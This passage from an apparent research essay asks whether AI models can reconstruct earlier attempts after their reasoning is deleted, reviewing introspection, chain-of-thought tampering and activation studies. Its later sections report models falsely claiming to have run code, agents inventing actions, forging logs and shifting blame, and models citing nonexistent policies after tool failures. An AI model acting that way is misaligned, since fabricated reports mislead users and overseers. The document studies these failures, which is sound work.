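Sometimes a trace of the attempt survives, such as an edit that a rewind failed to undo. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which this evidence should change the guess. For each approach, the model multiplies the prior probability by the probability that the approach would leave the evidence e, then divides by the total:

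P(i | e) = pᵢ P(e | i) / Σⱼ pⱼ P(e | j)

Suppose approach A leaves a particular edit 10 percent of the time and B leaves it 90 percent of the time. Multiplying each approach's initial probability by its rate gives 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for A and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for B. If these are the only two options, the probability of B is 0.18 / 0.22, or about 82 percent, although A was initially twice as likely. B's probability is lower if the other six approaches can leave the same edit. The table assumes that each of them does so 10 percent of the time.

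| Approach | Before seeing the edit | Leaves the edit | After seeing the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 15% |
| B | 20% | 90% | 69% |
| C to H together | 40% | 10% | 15% |

A model that can look at the files should name B if it finds the edit and A if it doesn't. It is then right in 54 percent of all sessions, 18 percent by naming B and 36 percent by naming A, compared with 40 percent without the files.

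The model's guess still depends on its estimates of how often it takes each approach and how often each approach leaves the edit. When the evidence is strong, the guess can be right even if the first estimate is badly wrong. Suppose the model overestimates how often it takes approach A, at 55 percent, and underestimates how often it takes B, at 5 percent. If A leaves the edit only once in a thousand runs and B nearly always leaves it, the model will still put the probability of B at about 99 percent when choosing between the two.

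In the date repair, the edit to the offset function shows almost conclusively what the model suspected, but the edits give no evidence about whether it considered the outside library.

### Training models to predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, tested how well models know their own habits. They asked a model what the second letter of its answer would be if it were given the series "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and asked for the next country. The model had to reply without any written reasoning. The researchers then gave it the actual series in a separate context at temperature 0. If it answered "Togo", the right prediction was "o". They also asked the model to predict whether a number it gave would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They asked about a property of the answer because a model could predict the whole answer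 by ignoring the hypothetical wording and just responding to the prompt.

Without special training, the models did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer to that type of question. The researchers then trained each model further on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. On six datasets not used in this training, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

A model could have learned to predict its own behaviour from the examples alone, as any other model could. To check, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples about the first. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's only 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 percent on GPT-4o. Since each model predicted itself better than the other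 did, a difference in general ability can't explain the advantage. A lack of data doesn't explain it either, because in a test with varying amounts of training, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama barely improved after 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2 percent. GPT-3.5, however, had an advantage of only 0.8 points when predicting itself.

To name its most likely approach, a model needs some sense of how likely each approach is. Suppose that, when asked for an animal, a model answers "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. It should then predict a 70 percent chance that the second letter of its answer is "a". On a task of this kind, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training on its own behaviour, but only to 21.3 with training across models. The drop to 8.7 is the most surprising result in the paper, because the training examples contained only answers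 at temperature 0 and so no information about probabilities. Llama improved less on other properties.

The advantage failed on longer outputs. GPT-4o couldn't predict even the third word of its answer better than the simple rule, and models struggled to name the main character of a story they would write. A model allowed to write out its reasoning could write the story and read off the name, but that would be a new run, which matches the original only with probability Σ pᵢ². Predicting a repair session is much more like predicting the story than predicting the second letter of a country, so these experiments give little reason to expect models to guess well about withheld attempts at long tasks. Temperature 0 also made the predictions easier in one respect, since there was no random draw to guess.

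In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any hypothetical questions. On prompts where its answers had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found a similar pattern in models' explanations of their answers. After training, the explanations fitted the models' current behaviour better than their original behaviour, and this held for four further models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

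Both papers treat this as a sign of real self-knowledge, but it can mislead a model about its past. If a company updates the model between the attempt and the question, an accurate self-prediction describes what the new version would do. Where the two versions differ, a model that predicts itself better will more often be wrong about what the old version tried.

### Whether the self matters

The comparison between two models allows a simpler explanation. Models may predict each other better the more alike they are, and every model is most like itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes work that found no benefit from being the same model beyond this similarity. Lindsey still concludes that models predict themselves better than other models do, because they have access to their own learned concepts. He does not conclude that they are explicitly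 aware of their own processing.

Several studies in 2025 found that models had no clear advantage in judging themselves. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' answers about sentences with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences, and found no clear evidence of introspection in judgements of grammar. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), models had no consistent advantage over other models in predicting whether their own answers would be correct, with or without fine-tuning. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models to judge whether a sentence had been generated at a high or low sampling temperature, and they judged their own sentences no better than other models did.

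*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that, even without fine-tuning, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them across its tasks (p = 0.021). In one task, a model had to give a particular word of an answer it hadn't yet written, and ten models were right between 38 and 60 percent of the time. The paper gives the range of positions for that word as first to tenth in one place and first to third in another, and earlier words are probably easier to predict.

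Another of their tasks more closely resembles asking a model about an attempt it can't see. A model reasoned through an ethical dilemma ten times, and the researchers recorded how often it chose each of two actions. They then asked it to predict, without reasoning, which action it would choose after thinking. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers to the dilemma were. So a model can have some idea of what it will conclude before it reasons. But there were only two possible outcomes, and the researchers didn't ask the model to predict how it would reach its choice.

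*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also supports the idea that models have an advantage in explaining themselves. In all five model families it tested, a model's explanation of its own answer helped others predict its behaviour more than a different model's explanation of the same answer did. But the model could see the answer it was explaining, which it can't do after a rewind.

Two larger studies from August and September 2026 are less encouraging. Zeng and colleagues tested 18 models on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour. A model that changes its answer in only 5 percent of cases can score 95 percent by always saying that it won't, so they subtracted the score of a simple rule, such as always giving the most common answer. On the resulting scale, 0 means no better than the rule and 1 is the maximum. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 0.147.

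Some of the mistakes were about what a model usually does. Claude Opus 4.7 put the chance that it would call certain built-in functions in a short program at 0.92, because it considered this the standard method, but it did so in only one of five runs. If 0.92 were right, a result that low would occur about once in 5,000 sets of five runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the researchers did pick this case as an example of failure. If asked about a withheld attempt, the model would probably have named the built-in functions, even though it usually used another method. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro denied that a misleading sentence would change their answer to an arithmetic problem, but it changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten.

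Zeng and colleagues also had models predict each other after fine-tuning. Qwen sometimes predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself. Self-prediction had an advantage on one kind of question in one pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, but no consistent advantage overall.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked twelve models to predict how often they would behave in a certain way under different conditions, then compared the predictions with their behaviour. The nine evaluations covered behaviours such as giving in to a user who wrongly objects. When the models could see the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with their real behaviour. When they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28. Each model's predictions also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, with a difference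 of only 0.02. The models seem to have mostly described how AI assistants tend to behave, and they understated their harmful behaviour when asked about themselves.

These negative results contradict *Looking Inward* less directly than they seem to, because Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across many prompts, whereas Binder and colleagues asked about the answer to one prompt. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can compute its answer to a single prompt internally and then report on it, but can't do this for a rate, because no single computation contains one. Consistent with this, their fine-tuning on single prompts improved predictions for single prompts but not for rates. A withheld attempt is a single-prompt case, because the rewind restores one particular context. *Looking Inward* is therefore the better guide here, although its tasks were far shorter.

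Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that the models in *Looking Inward* used information that outsiders lacked, but deny that this is introspection in a strong sense. The models may have simulated their answer and read off a property of it, without representing their own internal states as such. The distinction matters for claims about self-awareness, but much less for guessing what a model tried earlier. If a simulation reliably gave the most likely approach, the model would have the best guess available. A general theory of AI assistants would work just as well if it were accurate, and another model could then make the guess.

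### Whether a correct guess is knowledge

Suppose the model says after a rewind that it tried approach A, and it did. If it tries A in only 40 percent of runs, this is a lucky guess, since the model would have been wrong in most sessions of this kind. It is harder to decide whether the model knows what it tried if it takes A in 99 runs out of 100 and has good reason to believe that it does.

One can argue that a model knows what it tried if its guesses about this are right 99 percent of the time. People often claim to know what they did from habit alone. Someone who locks the front door every morning may say they know they locked it today, even if they don't remember doing so. If knowledge only requires a true belief from a reliable method, the model's correct guesses may well qualify.

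The objection is that the guess doesn't depend on what happened. In the one run out of a hundred where the model took approach B, the context after the rewind would be the same as in the other 99, and the model would still name A with the same confidence. Similarly, a person with one ticket in a large lottery is almost certainly right to expect to lose, but most people wouldn't say that the person knows this before the draw.

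*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes that a model's report about an internal state counts as introspective only if it is accurate and a causal process links the state to the report. The paper is about states at the time of the report, but one can apply the same condition to a past attempt. After a complete rewind, the attempt and the guess both result from the weights and the restored context, but the attempt has no effect on the guess. If an edit from the attempt remains, the attempt affects the guess through that edit. A model that is 82 percent confident it took approach B may not yet know this, but its belief now depends on what it did, and more evidence of the same kind could turn the belief into knowledge.

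The objection seems stronger, because the user asked about one particular attempt. A correct guess based only on habit is therefore better described as a true belief about what the model tried than as knowledge, even if it is well founded. A well-calibrated model can still know, for example, that it starts with approach A about four times in ten, and it can give the user that figure with its guess. If a log later shows that the model used approach B, the guess was wrong, but A was still the best answer it could have given from that context.

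## Recognising one's own past reasoning

People who can't recall a name often recognise it in a list. Similarly, a model that can no longer see an earlier attempt might write several possible accounts of it and recognise the true one.

Suppose a log has kept the reasoning trace from the attempt, and the user mixes it with 99 new traces that the same model has just written from the same context. All 100 are independent draws from one distribution, so nothing in the text can mark the real one. Any method of choosing is right 1 percent of the time, even a method that picks the most typical trace. The model's chances improve if other models wrote the 99 decoys. Bayes' rule gives each candidate trace r the weight

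w(r) = p(r) / g(r),

where p(r) is the probability that the model itself would write r, and g(r) is the probability that the source of the decoys would. The chance that r is the real trace is its share of the total weight. If the model wrote the decoys, p and g are equal and every candidate has the same weight. If another model wrote them, traces that suit the first model better than the second have more weight.

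A model may be able to recognise a text as the kind it would write, but not that it wrote the text on a particular occasion. If the model itself generates the candidates for what it tried earlier, recognition adds nothing to what it could already guess, unless other evidence survives, such as a stray edit.

### Altered reasoning traces

Recognising authorship could still help a model that receives a trace labelled as its own. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested this ability in GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. They took the models' traces for 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), 200 questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro) and 30 competition mathematics problems (AIME 2025). They altered some of the traces in one of six ways and put them back where the model's reasoning normally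 goes.

| Edit | When the model judged whether the trace had changed | How often it found the place (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| One irrelevant step inserted | during and after reasoning | 42.5–89.5% |
| One step deleted | not tested | low single digits |
| Second half deleted | after reasoning | not tested |
| One step paraphrased | not tested | low single digits |
| Whole supplied trace paraphrased | during reasoning | not tested |
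| Another model's trace substituted | during and after reasoning | not tested |

In the tests of whether a trace had changed, half the traces were unaltered, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The prompt warned the models that someone might have modified their reasoning. Without this warning, the models performed at chance and didn't remark on anything odd.

Even with the warning, accuracy after reasoning was usually just above 50 percent. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, most results for traces missing their entire second half did not differ significantly from chance. Substituting another model's trace gave similar results. To test judgments during reasoning, Napa and colleagues gave the model the first half of a trace and had it continue the reasoning, solve the problem and note any changes. Accuracy was generally no better than after reasoning, and was sometimes below chance.

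The tests could have missed a weak ability. With 200 questions, a model needs to score about 57 percent to differ significantly from chance, and with 30 it needs about 68 percent. But a model that could reliably recognise its own reasoning should have had little trouble spotting a trace that stopped halfway or came from another source.

Napa and colleagues also had the models look for insertions and missing halves in traces by other models. The models did about as well as on their own traces, with no significant difference on MMLU-Pro for any model. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models notice abnormal reasoning in general and have no special knowledge of their own reasoning. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a model can notice the inserted sentence about the Amazon rainforest without knowing the style of the trace's author. Substitution is a fairer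 test because only the author has to differ. Even on that test, some successes had little to do with style. Qwen flagged one substituted trace because the trace mixed up the labels of the answer options, and another because its conclusion contradicted its own calculation.

### Why insertions are easier to find

In a separate test, the researchers told the models whether one step had been inserted, deleted or paraphrased, and asked them to find it. On MMLU-Pro, the models found between 42.5 percent (GPT-OSS) and 89.5 percent (Qwen) of the insertions, but almost none of the deletions or paraphrases. Those low single-digit scores may be no better than guessing, since a random choice in a fifty-step trace is right 2 percent of the time.

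A model can detect an irrelevant insertion from the text alone, for example by finding a sentence about the rainforest in a solution to a geometry problem. A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the meaning, and a deletion leaves only a gap, which may not look suspicious because reasoning traces often jump from one idea to another. When the inserted step was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the step before, accuracy at detecting a change fell well below chance. Failure to notice the insertions would not explain this if half the traces were unaltered, since a model that always answered "no" would then score 50 percent.

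Models did find a few deletions and paraphrases where the rest of the trace followed a strict pattern. Kimi noticed that one trace covered options A to G but skipped H and went on to I. It also spotted a paraphrase that began "Option D suggests" where all the other options had the same plain formula. A careful human reader could have found both. In the date repair, removing only the sentence about the outside library would leave no such gap, because nothing later in the trace depends on it.

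### Closed models

Napa and colleagues suspect that closed frontier models would do best, but couldn't test them because the models' services don't let developers insert a reasoning trace. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) instead inserted text into the visible reply of some of these models and labelled it as thinking, though they note that this is not the same as a hidden trace. They also inserted the start of an answer or a whole earlier reply.

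The researchers collected questions of taste to which a model always gave the same answer, such as whether it preferred indie games or blockbusters. They then inserted text that argued for the other option and asked the model, without letting it reason, whether anyone had inserted part of its earlier output. Claude Opus 4.5 detected the insertion in 9 to 35 percent of cases, depending on where the text was, and never identified its own text as inserted. With the most favourable prompting, it detected 95 percent of the inserted thinking, so the low figures partly reflect how the researchers asked.

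A model could also object to an opinion without recognising that the text came from elsewhere, so Wang and colleagues separately recorded whether the model returned to its usual preference. Across all models, this return had almost no correlation with detecting foreign text (r = 0.08). Text that opposed the model's preference mainly affected the return, while a foreign style mainly affected detection. Anthropic's models were much more likely to recognise thinking as foreign when another model had reworded it.

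In longer sessions, the models' judgments about authorship depended on things that have little to do with it. GPT-5.2 and Gemini claimed successful attempts at programming problems as their own more often than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 denied making nearly all the attempts, including most of its own successful ones. Opus 4.5 separated its own attempts from others' fairly well, but one cue it mentioned was a hidden formatting tag that the test software had added to GPT-5.2's messages. The preference for successful attempts is a particular problem when a user asks about a failed one, since the model may deny making it simply because it failed.

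Wang and colleagues then replaced single replies in ordinary conversations, so that all models judged the same material. Opus 4.6 did best, with a score of 0.80, meaning it would rate a replaced reply as more suspicious than an original one 80 percent of the time. When asked only to continue the conversation, however, models almost never remarked on the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

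### Did you mean to say that?

These tests changed the text that a model reads. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey changed the model's activations instead. Anthropic first presented this work in October 2025, in *Signs of introspection in large language models*, so the newest model in it is Claude Opus 4.1.

Lindsey records a model's activations when a user asks it to talk about a word such as "bread", then subtracts the average activations for many other words. The result is a list of numbers that roughly represents bread. Adding this list to the model's activations during another task is called concept injection.

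In one experiment, Lindsey asks Claude to read a sentence and name the word that comes to mind. Lindsey forces the answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude normally calls it an accident. But if Lindsey injects the concept of bread while Claude processes the sentence, before the forced answer, Claude often says that it meant to say the word, and may invent a reason why bread came to mind.

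Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. Injecting the matching concept made Opus 4.1 less likely to deny intending the word, but only in a certain range of layers, and the effect was strongest just over halfway through the network. Injecting an unrelated concept controlled for the effect of tampering in general. Injecting the right concept later, while the model read the question about its intention, had no similar effect. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, so the injection had not overwritten what it read. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1 but also appeared in many other models.

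A related experiment gives clearer success rates. Lindsey told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. None of Anthropic's released models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. To check that injection didn't make models say yes to any question, Lindsey also asked unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Injection didn't increase the number of yes answers.

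Critics mostly accept that models detect something, but disagree about what it is. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the detection experiment in large open models. The models could often tell that something unusual had happened without being able to name the concept, and guessed common, concrete words instead. Singh and colleagues grant that detection can be accurate, but ask whether the model must represent its own states to do this, or only be sensitive to an irregularity that it then reports. By contrast, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection to many components working together rather than one simple bias. It reports no false positives across varied prompts, and detection improved by about 50 percent when the researchers suppressed the model's tendency to refuse.

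A model that can only detect an irregularity in its history still can't say what it tried. The criticism applies less directly to the "bread" experiment, where the injected concept had to match the forced word.

### Where the intention came from

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) located an intention of this kind in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it found that food interesting. Llama tends to settle on one topic before it writes its first word. When the researchers started its answer with "Haggis is" and asked whether those words had been inserted, it usually said yes.

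They then replaced the stored activations for the user's request with those for a different request, "Describe haggis". The visible text stayed the same, and they could make the replacement as late as when the model began to judge its answer. In the five subjects they tested this way, the probability of answering "inserted" fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four and to 0.16 in the fifth. Conversely, in all eight subjects, a mismatched replacement could make the model say that someone had inserted an answer it had freely written.

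In both studies, the intention was in the activations for text that came before the answer, and a server can always recompute those activations from the same request. Without tampering, they contain a kind of self-prediction, namely what the request would lead the model to say. They do not record the random draws made afterwards, as the model sampled its answer.

Suppose the user asks in the third turn of the date repair, "Did you mean to edit the offset function?" If the reasoning is still in the context, the model can compare the edit with the plan it wrote just before. Otherwise, it can only judge how likely the edit is given the remaining text. It could then wrongly deny that it meant to make the edit if the edit made sense only because of an unusual idea in the deleted reasoning, though neither study tested this.

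Asvin G. and Lindsey also found a less explicit form of recognition. Large models were more certain about the next token when reading their own answers than other models' answers to the same questions. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. This signal could help a model tell its own traces from another model's, but not a past trace from a new one it could have written just as easily. The study also used older models, which read answers to simple prompts rather than long sessions with tools.

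### What remains after deletion

In Hangman, the activations for the host's opening reply may depend on GALAXY, but recomputing them from the shortened text removes that information. The information remains only if the server deletes the stored activations for the reasoning but keeps the original ones for the reply.

After deleting a passage from a long text, a server can save computation by keeping the stored activations for the text that follows instead of processing that text again. *KVEraser* (2026) describes these activations as contaminated by the deleted passage, and shows that exact erasure requires recomputing all of them, however short the passage was. *Memory as a cache* (2026) likewise notes that hiding the stored entries for a passage doesn't put an ordinary model in the state of one that never read it. The activations therefore keep a trace of the passage, but the trace may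 not contain anything the model can use.

Experiments that discard part of a model's stored reasoning to save memory suggest that the model can't make up for the loss. In *StepKV* (2026), researchers removed completed steps from the stored activations of a model working with tools. Performance fell in every setting, most of all when they removed the step just before the current one. But the steps included tool calls and results as well as reasoning, and performance could fall even if some trace of the removed reasoning remained. *SkipKV* (2025) reports that models often write more after losing stored entries, perhaps because they reconstruct missing steps.

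A model can be trained to keep useful information about discarded reasoning in its activations. In the system described in *AbridgeKV* (2026), the model writes 512 tokens and then reads a few special pause tokens, whose activations summarise the block. The software discards the activations for the original 512 tokens, and the model continues from the summary. The model learns to summarise this way because training rewards correct predictions of later text. An ordinary model has had no such training, and even a trained model would lose the summary if the server recomputed everything from the visible text.

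Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of an untrained residue in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose text was fixed in advance. They then stopped the injection, kept the stored activations and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The visible text was the same with and without the injection, so only the stored activations could reveal it.

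The probability of "yes" was 0.3 percent after an injection and 0.2 percent without one. These probabilities rose to 39.9 and 0.8 percent when the prompt also included a document explaining how models might access such information. Under the best of 24 prompts, the model's choice from a list of nine concepts carried 1.66 bits of information about the right one, out of a maximum of about 3.17 bits (log₂ 9). The model almost always recognised programming but never recognised cats or bread.

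Part of the effect may be less specific than this suggests, because injection also raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points on confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The helpful document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. Still, random noise of the same size had almost no effect on Qwen, which could often tell one concept from another.

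Pearson-Vogel and colleagues show that a model can sometimes report information that exists only in its stored activations. However, they injected one strong concept across the middle third of the network. Deleted reasoning would leave a mixture of many weaker traces, which the model might use without being able to describe them. In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, small models that had learned to play a board game without written reasoning gave wrong reasons for moves they had just computed.

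Researchers could test this directly with hangman. They would have a model choose a word in its reasoning and write its opening reply, then make two copies of the game. In the first, the server would discard the activations for the reasoning but keep the original ones for the reply. In the second, it would recompute the reply's activations from the visible text alone. If the model revealed the original word more often in the first copy over many games, the stored activations must have preserved some information from the deleted reasoning. No published study appears to have run this test.

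## Asking a model what it did

A user who wants to know what a model did earlier will usually ask it. The model nearly always answers, but the answer can be false for three reasons. The model may lack the record, as in the date repair after the harness deletes the thought about an outside library. It may have the record but misread it, for example by mistaking a command it only planned for one it ran. Or it may read the record correctly and still tell the user something else, which is misreporting. The false answers look alike to the user, but restoring the deleted reasoning would help only with the first problem.

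Some false answers are confabulations, plausible accounts of the model's past that aren't based on any record of it. The best-known set of examples came from an early version of OpenAI's o3, which claimed to have run programs on a computer it didn't have.

### The lost prime

In April 2025, the AI research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which reports that o3 often claimed to have run code in tests where it had no tool for doing so. Transluce collected more than a thousand conversations. People wrote the user's messages in some, and in others Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the user and tried to draw out false claims about actions. Language models then classified the transcripts, and the researchers searched them with Docent, Transluce's tool for finding behaviour that matches a plain-language description.

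In the main example, a user asked for a random prime number of 512 bits, which has 154 or 155 digits. The exchange went roughly like this:

1. o3 gave a number and claimed that it had passed standard tests for primality.
2. Pressed about the tests, o3 described running them in Python.
3. The user pointed out that the number wasn't prime. o3 kept to its story and blamed a mistake in copying the number into the chat.
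4. The user asked for the real prime. o3 replied that it had closed the Python session and no longer had the number.

Only about one in 177 odd numbers of this size is prime, and a real test would almost certainly have rejected this one. The excuses are plausible, though, because a copying error would be the most likely explanation if someone really had tested a prime and then sent a composite number. Given the conversation so far, a person in that position might well have written each reply. In another conversation, o3 claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and to have copied the results into its answer.

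These conversations don't show how often o3 invented actions in ordinary use, because Claude was steering them towards invented actions. They are better suited to comparing models under the same pressure. Transluce found that OpenAI's o-series models, which reason before answering, falsely claimed more often than its GPT models to have used a code tool.

### What deletion can explain

Transluce suggested deleted reasoning as one of several causes. At the time, o-series models lost their reasoning trace after each turn. When the user asked how o3 had checked the prime, the context held the request, the number and the claim to have tested it, but not the reasoning o3 had written before replying. So o3 had to come up with a plausible explanation for its reply without access to that reasoning.

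This is a reasonable account of the later steps. The hosts in Hangman were in the same position, and they failed in most games without their reasoning and succeeded in most games with it. The case for o3 is stronger because the released version could use tools in the middle of its reasoning, such as searching the web or analysing data with Python, according to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini. If a harness deletes those calls along with the reasoning, the remaining text is the same whether the model ran a test or invented one.

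Once its earlier reasoning has been removed, a model that has usually run the tests it reports does best to answer yes to "Did you run that?" If someone switches the tools off and the model still reports a test, that answer is wrong every time. A careful model could avoid the mistake by checking its context for a list of available tools. Harnesses normally include one, so its absence is good evidence that no code ran.

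Deletion can't explain why a model invents an action in its first reply, as o3 did in step 1. There was no earlier turn, and o3 still had everything it had written, including its reasoning about the request. Deletion can make the error harder to catch later, because the model then reads its own false claim without the reasoning that might have shown that it was false.

### Inventions with nothing deleted

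Other models also invent actions in a first reply. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found four conversations in which a chat model presented invented output as the result of running code. In two more, the model claimed to have visited a linked page, and in another it confirmed a reminder it had no way to set. Only some of the users noticed and objected. According to the study, even a correct answer about a small piece of code doesn't show whether any program ran, since a model can often work out the result without running the code.

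Coding agents do this with higher stakes. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a catalogue of safety failures, counts 86 incidents in which an agent claimed to have done or investigated something without evidence that it had. One agent repeatedly insisted that it had reverted an unauthorised configuration change when it hadn't. In another 53 incidents, the agent forged evidence such as terminal logs. One of these agents caused a crash, then made up a history of code changes that shifted the blame. An agent can therefore invent both an action and a record of it. People report the failures they notice and not the sessions that go well, so these counts are weak evidence of how common such claims are.

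The harness can cause such inventions too. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) looked for fabricated tool use in runs where 13 models had reached a wrong answer. The share of these runs with fabricated tool use ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5 percent for Hermes 3, a small open model. In this harness, a model is supposed to write an action, wait for the tool's output and then write a final answer. Among the wrong runs by commercial models, 469 contained no tool call. In 462 of those, the model had written the action and the final answer together. The harness didn't stop the model after the action, and it ended the run when it found a final answer, before the tool could start. The final answer therefore gave a predicted result instead of the tool's output.

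In those runs, the tool never produced a record, so none was missing from the context. The model wrote the whole sequence without a break, much as it might have when completing someone else's transcript. A user or model reading such a transcript in a later turn would find an action followed by a result. The interface made a large difference. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61 percent of runs in this harness and in 93.5 percent with built-in function calling.

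That matters because models give a lot of weight to claims in a log. *Claim Laundering* (2026) studied models that decide whether an agent's current step is complete, and found that they relied more on logged claims than on the agent's latest observation. A false claim can therefore do harm long after the turn in which the model made it. In two simulated settings, household tasks and online shopping, deleting the agent's record from the input helped the model notice failures that were visible in the observation. But the record also contained information about progress that the model needed, and without it the model rejected some steps that had gone well.

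### Failures in plain view

In the cases so far, the model had no result to report. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi and Kenzhebayev, 2026) tests what happens when the model has the relevant record and the record shows a failure. The benchmark has 1,024 items that imitate lookups in 16 kinds of company system. The model must call a tool, which always returns one of eight kinds of unusable result, so the honest reply is that the lookup failed.

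With a system prompt like those in real products, 14.10 percent of replies were dishonest by the paper's definition: the model either asserted a value that the returned data couldn't support, or declined to answer and cited a policy or limitation that didn't exist. The second kind is easy to overlook because the reply contains no false value. The rate was 10.17 percent with a neutral prompt and 24.67 percent with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a popular framework for building agents. None of the nine audited frameworks includes instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails.

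Dishonest replies nearly disappeared when one added sentence required the model to write a status line, either OK or FAILED, before answering. They fell from 97 of 688 items (14.10 percent) to 6 (0.87 percent). In the paired comparison, 92 items improved and one got worse.

The models could therefore tell from the text in front of them that the lookup had failed. This rules out a missing record as the main cause and is evidence against a deep inability to read one. It is less clear whether the models had noticed the failure the first time. The status line may have stopped them from hiding a failure they had already noticed, or it may have prompted a check they would otherwise have skipped. Sethi and Kenzhebayev attribute the effect to the model having a named state for failure, which fits either explanation.

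The equivalent in the date repair would be a harness that required the model to label each edit "tested, passed", "tested, failed" or "not tested" before describing it. The label would also stay in the visible history, where the model could use it in later turns.

### Why o3 might have claimed to run code

Deletion can't account for the first reply, so the cause must be something in o3's training or in the test conditions. Transluce's main suggestion was reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes, in which a program or another model scores the final answer and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a correct answer gets 1 and anything else gets 0, admitting "I can't test primes here" gets 0, while a made-up number has some small probability p of getting 1. Under this rule, guessing never scores lower than admitting the limitation.

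A penalty for wrong answers would change this. If the penalty is c, guessing has an expected reward of p − (1 − p)c, which is negative whenever c is greater than p/(1 − p). For a random odd number of 512 bits, p is about 1/177, so a penalty of only 0.006 would make the admission the better choice. But the scorer has to recognise the wrong answer, and someone has to have thought to penalise it. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem in its research on false answers, which found that some training data rewards a confident guess more than an honest admission of uncertainty.

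Rewarding a model for outcomes could also encourage it to imitate a tool. On some tasks, working through a program line by line as a computer would may well improve the answer. The model could then misread its own reasoning and say it had run the program, because the trace would contain text that looks very like program output.

A third possibility is a mismatch between training and testing, because o3 learned to work with tools and Transluce tested it without them. Its habits of describing its work would have been roughly accurate during training but false in the tests.

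A simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on reward, is that models imitate the text they learn from. People wrote most of that text, and people who explain how they found a large prime really did run a program. A model that imitates them will mention a terminal, a laptop and a copying mistake. This accounts for the MacBook better than the other explanations do, since it is hard to see what reward could have taught o3 to name a make and year of computer. It accounts less well for the difference between the o-series and the GPT models, which learned from similar text.

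The explanations don't exclude each other, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | Invented action in the first reply | False answer to a follow-up | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted reasoning | no | yes | keeping the reasoning |
| Rewards for outcomes alone | yes | yes | a penalty for unsupported claims during training |
| Trained with tools, tested without | yes | yes | restoring the tool, or stating that there is none |
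| Imitation of human writers | yes | yes | training on accurate accounts of the model's own work |

The higher rate in the o-series doesn't distinguish between the first two rows, because those models had both more training on outcomes than the GPT models and reasoning traces that the service could delete. The GPT models had no reasoning traces.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could separate these causes with an open model, because they control both its context and its training. They would give it problems that call for computation, with a working code tool in half the conversations and none in the rest. A log outside the context would record every program that ran. They would start by counting the program runs the model invented in its first replies, because deletion can't have caused those.

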